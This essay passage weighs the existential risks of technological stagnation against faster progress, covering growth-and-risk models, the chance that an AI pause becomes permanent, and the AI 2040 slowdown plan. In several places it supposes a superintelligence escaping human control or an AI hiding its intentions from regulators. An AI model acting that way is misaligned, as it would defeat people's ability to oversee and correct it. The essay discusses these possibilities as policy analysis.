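Whether a slow or halted civilisation could survive for so long depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows the longer a civilisation remains in a given condition, such as being exposed to asteroids or nuclear weapons that could destroy it. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from a particular step, such as first building a new technology, and ends once the step is over. His example was crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

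Bostrom then imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down technology, the economy and political institutions together, while everyday life continues at its normal pace. Speeding up means fewer years of exposure to state risk, which improves humanity's chances if safer conditions lie ahead. But it also gives researchers fewer working days to prepare for each transition, such as the arrival of AI.

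In 2014 Bostrom thought preparation mattered more. If technology froze at its current level, he thought an existential catastrophe within ten years was very unlikely, whereas ten more years of preparation might make later transitions much safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives a reason to doubt that waiting is this safe. Astronomers see an enormous number of stars but no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so something must usually prevent this. If the obstacle lies in our future, it is probably something other than AI that destroys its makers, because such an AI could itself spread through space. But the obstacle may equally lie in our past. If life almost never begins, for example, we would see no other civilisations whatever dangers lie ahead of us.

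### Small risks over long periods

Bostrom was judging a delay of ten years, whereas MacAskill argued in *What We Owe The Future* that stagnation lasting centuries or millennia would be dangerous. Progress might halt after people learn to engineer highly lethal viruses but before anyone develops reliable defences. Even a small yearly risk of disaster would then make one almost certain in time. He compared humanity to a climber without ropes on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if they stay put and is safe only at the top.

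The hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. If it stays at 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005%. A halt of two centuries would be much less dangerous, with an 82% chance of survival.

Nobody has measured the hazard rate. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a rate of 0.1% in his influential review of climate policy. Researchers know much more about natural dangers, because humanity has a long record of surviving them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record in a 2019 paper to put an upper bound on the natural extinction rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 each year, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would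 be 10%. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and the same reasoning suggests that the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

Only survivors can look back on their own history, which might make the past seem safer than it was. But the three researchers found that their bounds also fit the typical lifespans of other mammal species and the frequency of known natural disasters.

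The table shows the chance of surviving for different periods at three constant hazard rates.

| Hazard rate | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 870,000 (upper bound for natural extinction) | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

If nature were the only danger, the stalled civilisation in the October 2025 argument would have at least an 89% chance of surviving for 100,000 years, and the risk from waiting a thousand years would be only about 0.1%. Ord is right that natural disasters would eventually end a world that renounced technology, but this would probably take hundreds of thousands of years.

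We can't take the same reassurance from the record about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because our ancestors never faced them. The record is also evidence only about extinction, not about a collapse from which the survivors never recover. How long a civilisation would last after it stops advancing therefore depends mostly on the dangers it has created for itself.

### The area under the hazard curve

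Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) model these human-made dangers in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which includes both protective technologies, such as vaccines, and dangerous ones, such as engineered viruses. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e⁻ˣ.

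Suppose humanity spends 100 years at levels of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then 100 years at levels with a hazard rate of 0.3% a year, and is safe after that. Cumulative risk is 100 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.003, or 0.4, so the chance of survival is e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, each stage would last 50 years. Cumulative risk would fall to 0.2 and the chance of survival would rise to 82%.

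Humanity would reach the dangerous stage at either speed, but it would leave sooner by moving faster. The hazard rate would triple after 50 years instead of 100, so people living through the faster version might think that speed was making the world more dangerous. If humanity stopped advancing for good during that stage, the hazard rate would stay at 0.3% and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

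If later technology never makes the world safe enough for cumulative risk to stay finite, catastrophe is certain, and a constant speed-up that leaves the total infinite cannot make it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, if the hazard rate depends only on technology, speeding up all technology together never reduces the chance of long-term survival. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky".

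Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs and other dangers of the past century again. If this kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

However, a civilisation with no chance of surviving indefinitely may still have a long expected future. One that halts at an annual hazard rate of 0.01% will certainly suffer a catastrophe eventually, but it will last 10,000 years on average, whereas one that advances to a permanent annual rate of 1% will last only about 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way. Someone who doubts that technology will ever bring safety may therefore have a good reason to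 stop early.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worries that speeding ahead looks less attractive if the present is fairly safe and the coming peak in risk is high. If the hazard rate is 0.01% a year now, but further progress requires a century at 3% a year followed by safety, humanity has only a 5% chance of getting through. But if survivors would enjoy a million more years, the expected future from going ahead is about 50,000 years, five times as long as from halting. The choice then depends on how much one values a small chance of a very long future.

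### How wealth could buy safety

The hope that technology will eventually make the world safe has so far been only an assumption, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason for it. As people grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

In the model, *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and *x* is the share of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest by banning dangerous processes or paying for protection, such as systems that detect pandemics early. In the simulation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as an illustration:

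hazard rate = constant × *A* × *x*²

If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. But people could keep their old standard of living and spend all the gains on safety, which would halve *x* and cut the hazard rate to half its original level (2 × ¼ = ½).

Whether people would choose enough safety depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches an upper limit. A rich society then has little to gain from more consumption, so it devotes a growing share of its resources to safety, and the hazard rate falls quickly enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If *γ* is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with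 common economic estimates.

The hazard rate in this model first rises and then falls. Economists call a similar pattern in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve: pollution may rise as a country industrialises, then fall once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air. If existential risk follows the same path, we may be living in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that ends if humanity survives it.

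The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate reaches 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then falls, eventually by 0.4% a year. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival from now. Because the decline is slow, more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak.

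In this model, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, a fifty-year halt to all progress would lower it from 65% to about 62%. A permanent halt would lower it to zero, though for roughly the first three centuries the halted society would be more likely to have survived than the advancing one, because it would avoid the peak in risk. The case against stagnation is therefore strong for a permanent halt but modest for a pause of a few decades.

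These results do not require governments to care about the distant future. The simulated planner discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year. A planner who cared more about later generations would spend more on safety sooner.

### How this fits with Ord's result

Ord's finding that advancing progress can do harm is compatible with the model, because his finding concerns the value of the whole future and the model concerns the chance of surviving indefinitely. When progress itself brings about humanity's end, catastrophe is certain at any pace, so advancing progress makes it happen sooner without changing its probability.

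If the danger instead builds up over time and ends once technology reaches a safer level, an advancement raises the chance of reaching that level. In the simulation, skipping one year at a hazard rate of 0.1% raises the chance of survival by about 0.065 percentage points. For the million-year civilisation in the earlier example, that gain is worth about 325,000 units, compared with at most 999 from the advancement itself. So if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that an advancement lowers the risk, that effect would far outweigh its direct benefit.

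### When change itself is dangerous

It is less clear whether faster progress raises or lowers transition risk. Suppose the only danger comes from developing new technologies, and the yearly danger depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the years needed to develop the same technologies, so the total danger stays the same. This fits a series of experiments that are equally dangerous whether people run them together or one after another. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger, so the total doubles. If *ζ* is less than 1, faster progress reduces the total.

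Stopping completely is the safest choice in this case because people would never run the remaining experiments. So a permanent halt may be safer than any progress, even if fast progress is safer than slow progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response makes faster progress less dangerous, because governments take more precautions when more is happening at once. Until society begins giving up consumption for safety, which happens about 25 years from now in the simulation, a brief acceleration would reduce risk only if *ζ* is below 1. After that, with the simulation's values for the other parameters, it would reduce risk for any *ζ* below 5.

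The higher threshold also depends on the assumption that one precaution can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses does this, but safety equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates the benefit of shared precautions, and they do not present it as a thorough study of transition risk.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, adds that this rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

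A simplified example shows why. Suppose that *ζ* is 2 and that, at today's pace, humanity needs 100 years to reach safety, with a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 0.4% a year.

| Pace of progress | Years to reach safety | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of today's | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 35% |
| Half of today's | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 67% |
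| Today's | 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Twice today's | 50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% |

If the yearly state risk is 0.1% and the yearly transition risk is 0.4%, stopping would eventually lead to certain catastrophe, but slowing to half speed would be better than continuing at today's pace. If the two risks are swapped, the best pace is twice today's. 2PM is wrong to treat the paper as proof that pausing only adds danger, because a best pace above zero rules out stopping for ever but may still be slower than today's.

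### Whether danger would fall during a halt

The claim that a stagnant civilisation will inevitably suffer a catastrophe requires the yearly risk to stay above some minimum. But people could keep lowering that risk without inventing anything new, by improving treaties, disarming and practising emergency responses. Governments have already cut the world's nuclear arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000.

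Readers debated this when Aschenbrenner posted *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft that preceded the joint paper. One imagined a 1,000-year halt to research and expected the hazard rate to drop sharply, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Another replied that most of today's risk probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. Ord's estimate of roughly 20% for human-made risks this century mostly reflects technologies he expects later in the century. The second reader suggested that if the present risk were 1% a century, stopping research might reduce it only to 0.8%.

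A single drop in the hazard rate, whatever its size, would delay catastrophe but not prevent it. Reducing the rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, for example, would let a halted civilisation last ten times as long on average. If better institutions instead lowered a hazard rate of 0.1% steadily, by 1% of its value every year, the annual risks would never add up to more than 10%. A halted civilisation would then have about a 90% chance of escaping human-made catastrophe for ever, compared with 65% for the advancing civilisation in the simulation.

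Such a decline would have to continue for many centuries, through every change of government, and a society could lose its good institutions as well as improve them. The danger might even grow without new technology, as more people learned to use existing dangerous techniques. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues more broadly that society would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing. It also notes that stasis isn't necessarily more dangerous than progress, so people who agree that stagnation is unsafe can still disagree about whether to speed up AI or stop it.

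### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when everything that affects the hazard rate accelerates in balance. In one of their examples, speeding up only one part removes all chance of survival. The hazard rate in this example is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by society's vulnerability. Vulnerability is inversely proportional to the square of time, because safety policies improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. If dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. If the technology is sped up to grow with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard rate falls too slowly and cumulative risk becomes infinite, which makes catastrophe certain.

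Faster AI research also speeds up one field more than others, which Ord calls differential progress. Its effect would be closer to a general acceleration if AI also sped up vaccine development, monitoring and safety research.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that must divide its computing power between improving AI, making it safer and serving customers. The company faces state risk from operating its current model and transition risk from advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down for its own sake adds months of state risk without removing any transition risk. But if the company uses the time for safety research, what it learns makes every later model less dangerous.

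In a scenario that uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing AI at full speed over 18 months carries a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control of it. Gan considers a plan in which the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original path of development, reaching each milestone at most a year late. The plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to meet the scenario's limit on monthly risk. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how productive such research is, but they show how a short delay to AI could greatly reduce risk even in a world where a general halt to progress would be dangerous.

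### Whether governments would choose safety

The wealth argument also assumes that society chooses safety sensibly. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, objected that an early version of the model assumed away almost the whole problem in this way. By the same reasoning, he argued, the world would have no nuclear arsenals, and governments would have prepared for COVID-19 after the earlier SARS outbreak. But a country that pays to reduce global risk gets only a fraction of the benefit, and politicians care more about their own careers and terms of office. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear falling behind their rivals, and becoming richer does not remove that fear.

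Underinvestment in safety would raise the danger, but would not by itself change the conclusion that faster growth in all technology helps. Suppose governments gave survival a fifth of the weight that the simulated planner gives it. A rough calculation with the same formulas suggests that the hazard rate would peak about fifty years later and three times as high, and that the chance of long-term survival would fall from 65% to about 25%. Faster growth would still help because the hazard rate would still eventually decline.

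An arms race is more damaging to the argument. If richer countries spend much of their extra wealth on more dangerous weapons, growth may keep raising the hazard rate instead of eventually lowering it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on existential safety even by ordinary economic standards. But they reply that policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also deny that their results support light regulation, because growth in their model reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

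### Whether the time of perils will end

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will ever fall far enough. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for spending heavily to reduce it. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one. Permanently halving the risk raises that to nine, a large improvement but not an astronomical one. For the future to have astronomical value, the risk must fall to a very low level fairly soon and stay there.

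This could undermine the claim that stagnation would be nearly as bad as extinction. If an advancing civilisation would face the same dangers as a halted one, neither would last long, so the halted one would not have lost billions of years of flourishing by stopping.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but finds it unconvincing, as Harris (2023) explains in a *Summary* of a later version of the paper. Aschenbrenner's early model linked risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. More work on safety also may not be able to reduce every risk. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct them towards Earth. Finally, societies may not behave as the model recommends.

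Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It links the hazard rate directly to technology, which answers the complaint about consumption. But they still assume that safety measures can more than offset the dangers of new technology. If safety measures can't do this, catastrophe is unavoidable unless people give up all consumption. The doubts about how governments behave also remain.

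Thorstad left AI out of his paper, though he mentioned in a footnote that it might end the time of perils. In a comment on Harris's summary, Wei Dai argued that a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known danger and would no longer face surprises from new inventions. A halted civilisation would also be free of such surprises, but would have only the defences it already had. Another commenter thought it wishful to expect aligned AI to reduce every risk almost to zero for ever. If that commenter is right, escaping stagnation would bring a vast future only if the danger ended in some other way.

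### When faster science is worth its dangers

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) replaces some of these assumptions with forecasts. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, compares the benefits of science for health and income with the danger that it will help someone create deadly engineered pandemics. His estimates of the danger come from a 2022 tournament that included experts on the risks and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

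The typical expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1%, 100 times the typical superforecaster's estimate of 0.01%. Clancy finds that the expected returns to science are strongly positive if he leaves out the possibility that civilisation ends, even after he counts the deaths from more frequent and deadlier pandemics. If he includes that possibility, whether the returns are positive depends on which forecasts he uses and how much he values the long-run future.

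An example with invented benefits shows how much the choice of forecast matters. Suppose that a year of faster science is worth half a year of the present world's wellbeing, but adds a year to a period of danger that would otherwise last sixty years. Spreading the experts' 1% evenly over those sixty years gives an extra extinction risk of about 0.017%. Faster science is worthwhile only if extinction would destroy less than about 3,000 years of wellbeing at today's level. With the superforecasters' 0.01%, the limit rises to about 300,000 years. Someone who expects the future to contain billions of years' worth of such wellbeing would reject faster science on either forecast.

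Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable conclusion about faster progress because, in their model, it also ends the danger sooner. In the example, the danger starts a year sooner but ends on the same date. That could happen if transformative AI made engineered pandemics easy to prevent, but faster progress in biology didn't make that AI arrive any sooner. Faster biology would then only give people more time to misuse it before the AI arrived.

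Clancy thinks that several years of differential development, in which protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones, could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon. This need not mean slowing science, since funders could work towards goals other than speeding it up. He also thinks that if richer societies rightly put more weight on survival and less on extra consumption, that is a reason to put safety ahead of faster growth, other things being equal.

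## Could AI be blocked for good, and would more research now prevent it?

A pause to develop protective technologies is worthwhile only if it is unlikely to become permanent. In the earlier example, the chance of that had to be below about 1%. Nobody can measure this chance directly, but governments and scientists have halted other technologies, and some of those halts lasted much longer than people expected.

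### How a pause could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) describes three ways advanced AI might be blocked for good. Governments might ban it outright, out of the kind of fear many people have of human cloning. They might begin with a temporary pause and keep extending it. Or they might leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it.

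Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks a temporary pause would tend to continue by default. People who want to protect jobs or prefer things as they are could join the campaign to keep it. Regulators might demand proof that a new system was safe, which would be very hard to provide for an AI that could hide its intentions. He doubts that companies could meet that standard within decades, "or perhaps even centuries". Chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could train far more powerful systems almost as soon as it ended. Researchers call this stored-up potential a compute overhang. Governments that saw the jump in capability coming might extend the pause again, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

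Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on advanced AI at 10–50%. He counts legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he means systems that can do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking. A ban that delayed AI from 2040 to 2055 and then collapsed would count, so his estimate is not the chance of permanent stagnation.

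He discusses a permanent ban separately and gives no number for it. A stable world government might maintain a pause for centuries, until its citizens came to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. Some other disaster might then kill everyone. He does not find such scenarios "particularly plausible".

### Why a permanent ban might need a police state

Barnett doubts that a ban would last, because the rewards for cheating would be so large. A country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Most governments want to get rid of tax havens but have failed, because a small country gains so much by undercutting the others. The gains from breaking an AI ban would be far larger. He concludes that a lasting ban would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused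 to join.

Breaking a ban would also become cheaper every year. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing needed for computer vision about every nine months. Suppose a forbidden AI costs $1 billion to train today. If only hardware improves, and its price halves every two and a half years, the cost falls to $1 million in about 25 years. If algorithms also improve at the nine-month rate, the same fall takes less than six years. Controlling chips would therefore delay the AI only for a limited time. A permanent ban would also have to stop people from inventing and sharing better algorithms, which most countries treat as free speech. Barnett thinks that keeping AI out of reach for more than a few decades might take a global police state, though he calls this conclusion uncertain.

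He takes his picture of such a state from an earlier paper about dangerous inventions in general, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

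Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this in the 1930s might have closed every physics department. The dismissed physicists would have wondered why, some would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using informants, police raids and executions.

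The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A general remedy would need very effective policing and strong global governance. In one vignette, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output.

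Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's surveillance state would make further research safe, whereas the one Barnett fears would exist to prevent research.

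AI resembles the easy bomb only if dangerous systems become cheap enough for small groups to build. As long as training them takes enormous data centres, inspectors can watch the data centres instead of everybody. One commenter on Barnett's essay thought that if enforcement required total surveillance, people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting that. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in his Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* (2023), a survey of that year's debate about pausing AI. He says global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or don't comply, and he expects voters to abandon a ban once it affects their laptops.

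Barnett replied to the commenter that totalitarianism is not a remote possibility, since about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. His reply shows that many governments could impose harsh surveillance at home. It gives much less reason to expect them all to enforce the same ban for ever, because these autocracies are rivals and any of them could gain by breaking it.

### What happened to earlier bans

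Past bans offer some evidence about how long bans last, but the value of that evidence depends on how much people wanted the banned technology. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions such as secure laboratories, and went back to work. The technique soon became the basis of a new industry, so commercial demand was strong, though far weaker than the demand for AI today. The pause was short largely because researchers could identify precautions and take them.

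Barnett also lists the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, among the pauses that ended quickly. The United States stopped funding some of this work, resumed in 2017 with a new review process, and ordered another halt in May 2025, so governments can evidently bring back a pause they have lifted. But most of these researchers depended on public grants and had little to sell, so a government can stop their work by withholding money. That would not work on AI companies with private investors.

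Human cloning is the best example of a ban that has lasted. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that *WIRED* routinely presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002. Nearly thirty years after the sheep, many countries forbid human cloning and nobody is known to have done it. This is evidence against the view that people always build what they can. But the taboo was strong and demand was weak, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, most people who want children have other ways to have them, and no army would gain an advantage for decades, if ever.

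Nuclear power offered greater benefits. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was supposed to be three months. They never reopened, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. This is Barnett's clearest case of a temporary measure turning into a permanent one. However, Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the accident strengthened an existing policy. Germans could also burn coal and gas, build wind turbines, or import electricity from neighbours that kept their reactors.

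Nuclear power remained legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that capacity has been essentially flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Alexander points out that a new reactor opened in July 2023. Meanwhile, the American navy kept building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, where nothing else works as well. Strict rules and public fear held back civilian reactors, which had substitutes, but did not stop the military from building its own.

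The last of Barnett's main examples, nuclear testing, involved the strongest military interest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The treaty has lasted for more than sixty years, but it limited only where they could test, and they kept their weapons and went on improving them.

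Barnett later drew a similar lesson. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and in 2025 wrote *The future of AI is already written* with his colleagues Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because it had substitutes, and that nuclear weapons are the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. Treaties and other efforts have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but no major power has disarmed. The three expect AI to be even harder to give up, because it could increase productivity in almost every kind of work.

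Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people have more control than this. The Aztecs knew about the wheel but used it only on toys. Modern governments paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal. Drago also complains that Mechanize's view is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people failed to adopt offered no decisive advantage. These are good objections to the claim that technology must develop in a fixed order. But Mexicans did eventually adopt the wheel, and Drago wants to steer AI towards tools that assist workers, not to prevent powerful AI for ever.

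*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements over whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical, and concern the history and future of technological change. That fits this dispute, since both sides know the same examples of blocked technologies. None of those blocks has lasted nearly as long as permanent stagnation would require. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) considers a worldwide ban as one way humanity might survive the dangers of AI, and notes that no such ban has shaped technology for a thousand years.

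### Too hard to keep, or too hard to lift?

Barnett's two worries are in tension. If cheating on a ban is easy and profitable, the ban will fail and humanity will get AI late, perhaps from whoever cheated first. The world could suppress AI indefinitely only if cheating were harder than he suggests. His argument about world government therefore cannot count fully both against the feasibility of a long pause and as a measure of the harm it would do. He recognises this tension, and says the argument can be used in either way.

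The chance of a permanent block is the chance that a long ban begins, multiplied by the chance that nobody ever breaks or lifts it. Suppose the first is 30%, the middle of Barnett's range. If one such ban in a hundred lasts forever, the chance of a permanent block is 0.3%. If one in ten does, it is 3%. The reasons to think that bans leak make the lower figure more plausible. By 2025 Barnett and his colleagues thought it might be possible to delay AI, but that forgoing it entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities". This is compatible with his 2023 estimate, which required a delay of only ten years, but it suggests that permanent stagnation is very unlikely.

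A ban would not need a police state if hardly anyone wanted to break it. This is the danger in Bostrom's "permafrost", where stigma is the main barrier to AI. Alexander's example is housing in California, where local rules have come close to banning new construction. He thinks people a century ago would have called this impossible without a very effective police state. But a housing ban is easier to sustain, because nobody can hide a house and people who cannot afford California can move to Texas. A taboo on AI would have to hold in every country and every generation, even when a rival seemed about to break it.

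Cappelen and colleagues describe another way a ban might last. Leaders might realise that advanced AI would upset the arrangements that keep them in power, and ban it to protect themselves. Unlike a frightened public, they would have a continuing reason to enforce the ban. Lifland argued that a stagnant world would lack the technology to enforce uniformity for thousands of years, but a government that froze AI at its 2026 level could still use it to read messages and watch cameras on an enormous scale. That makes a very long ban easier to imagine than it was in 2022, although the regime would still need to control the whole world and never split into factions.

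### Pauses that can end

Supporters of a pause reply that a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to go ahead. A government that regrets a pause can lift it the next year, but if companies build a superintelligence that escapes human control, there may be no way to correct the mistake. Someone who doesn't know which course is better therefore has a reason to pause, because that leaves the option of going ahead later.

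The argument is strong for a short pause but weakens as the pause gets longer, because later governments may not be willing to lift it. Barnett points out that people in eastern Germany still vote differently from those in the west, decades after communist rule ended, and he fears that a harsh enforcement regime could have similarly lasting effects on the whole world. Lifting a pause also can't bring back the people who died during it.

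Most proposals try to prevent an endless pause by stating a condition for ending it. One idea from the 2023 debate is to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and only for as long as responsible developers can keep their lead. Another is to stop until governments have set up an agency to test new systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with a more demanding condition, which would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. That could take decades.

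David Manheim, who proposed the testing agency, came to accept that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it no longer served a purpose. That answers the fear that bans persist through inertia, but it applies only if people can agree that the purpose has gone. Nora Belrose, an opponent of pausing, predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture war almost unconnected to the state of safety research.

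Whether a pause ends therefore depends largely on the condition for lifting it. The biologists of 1975 could check whether a laboratory had the right equipment. It may be impossible to prove that an AI has no hidden intentions, but developers might be able to show that the risk is below an agreed level. An expiry date also helps, because those who want to continue the pause then have to win a new decision. It doesn't guarantee that the pause will end, as Germany's three-month moratorium shows.

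Some supporters think an early pause would also make later ones work better, because governments would learn how to count chips and inspect data centres, and companies would learn that their rivals really do stop. But if the first pause produced no visible results, voters and companies might refuse a second one when it mattered more. Many safety researchers also learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, which is a reason to save a short pause for later.

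### A delay until 2040

The most detailed recent proposal, *AI 2040*, is for a temporary slowdown. It is the July 2026 plan from the nonprofit AI Futures Project that Axios described. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. The organisation recommends this course but does not predict it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor.

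Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities until the mid-2030s, when they would stop at roughly the level of the most capable humans and use AI at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

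Most of Alexander's reasons for not waiting fifty years also suggest that a permanent ban would fail. Agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and by his account the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A country could use its hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI of its own, which the planners estimate would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let an ordinary university build one. Alexander also worries about the state risk from war, pandemics and political decay, which he thinks would justify a delay of "decades and not centuries".

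The date is a target, and the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved the safety problem, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Barnett warned about this kind of extension. But in this plan the world pauses only after it has AI that can do most human work. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Even if the pause at that level never ended, this civilisation would already have transformative AI and could use it to continue most other research.

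Kokotajlo worries more that the deal will collapse than that it will never end. Countries would have built many more data centres by then, so a renewed race to superintelligence could go even faster than the one they had stopped. He therefore wants them to agree to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. The planners estimate only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt anything like their plan.

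### Would more research prevent a ban?

Even if a permanent ban is possible, faster AI research may do little to prevent it. If Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is right, humanity will eventually build advanced AI unless science and technology effectively stop. Extra research would then mostly change when advanced AI is built, which matters little in the long run.

Mechanize's founders write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". Anyone who believes this can still want faster progress for the sake of people alive today. But they cannot also claim that their work saves civilisation from permanent stagnation, because they believe others would do it anyway.

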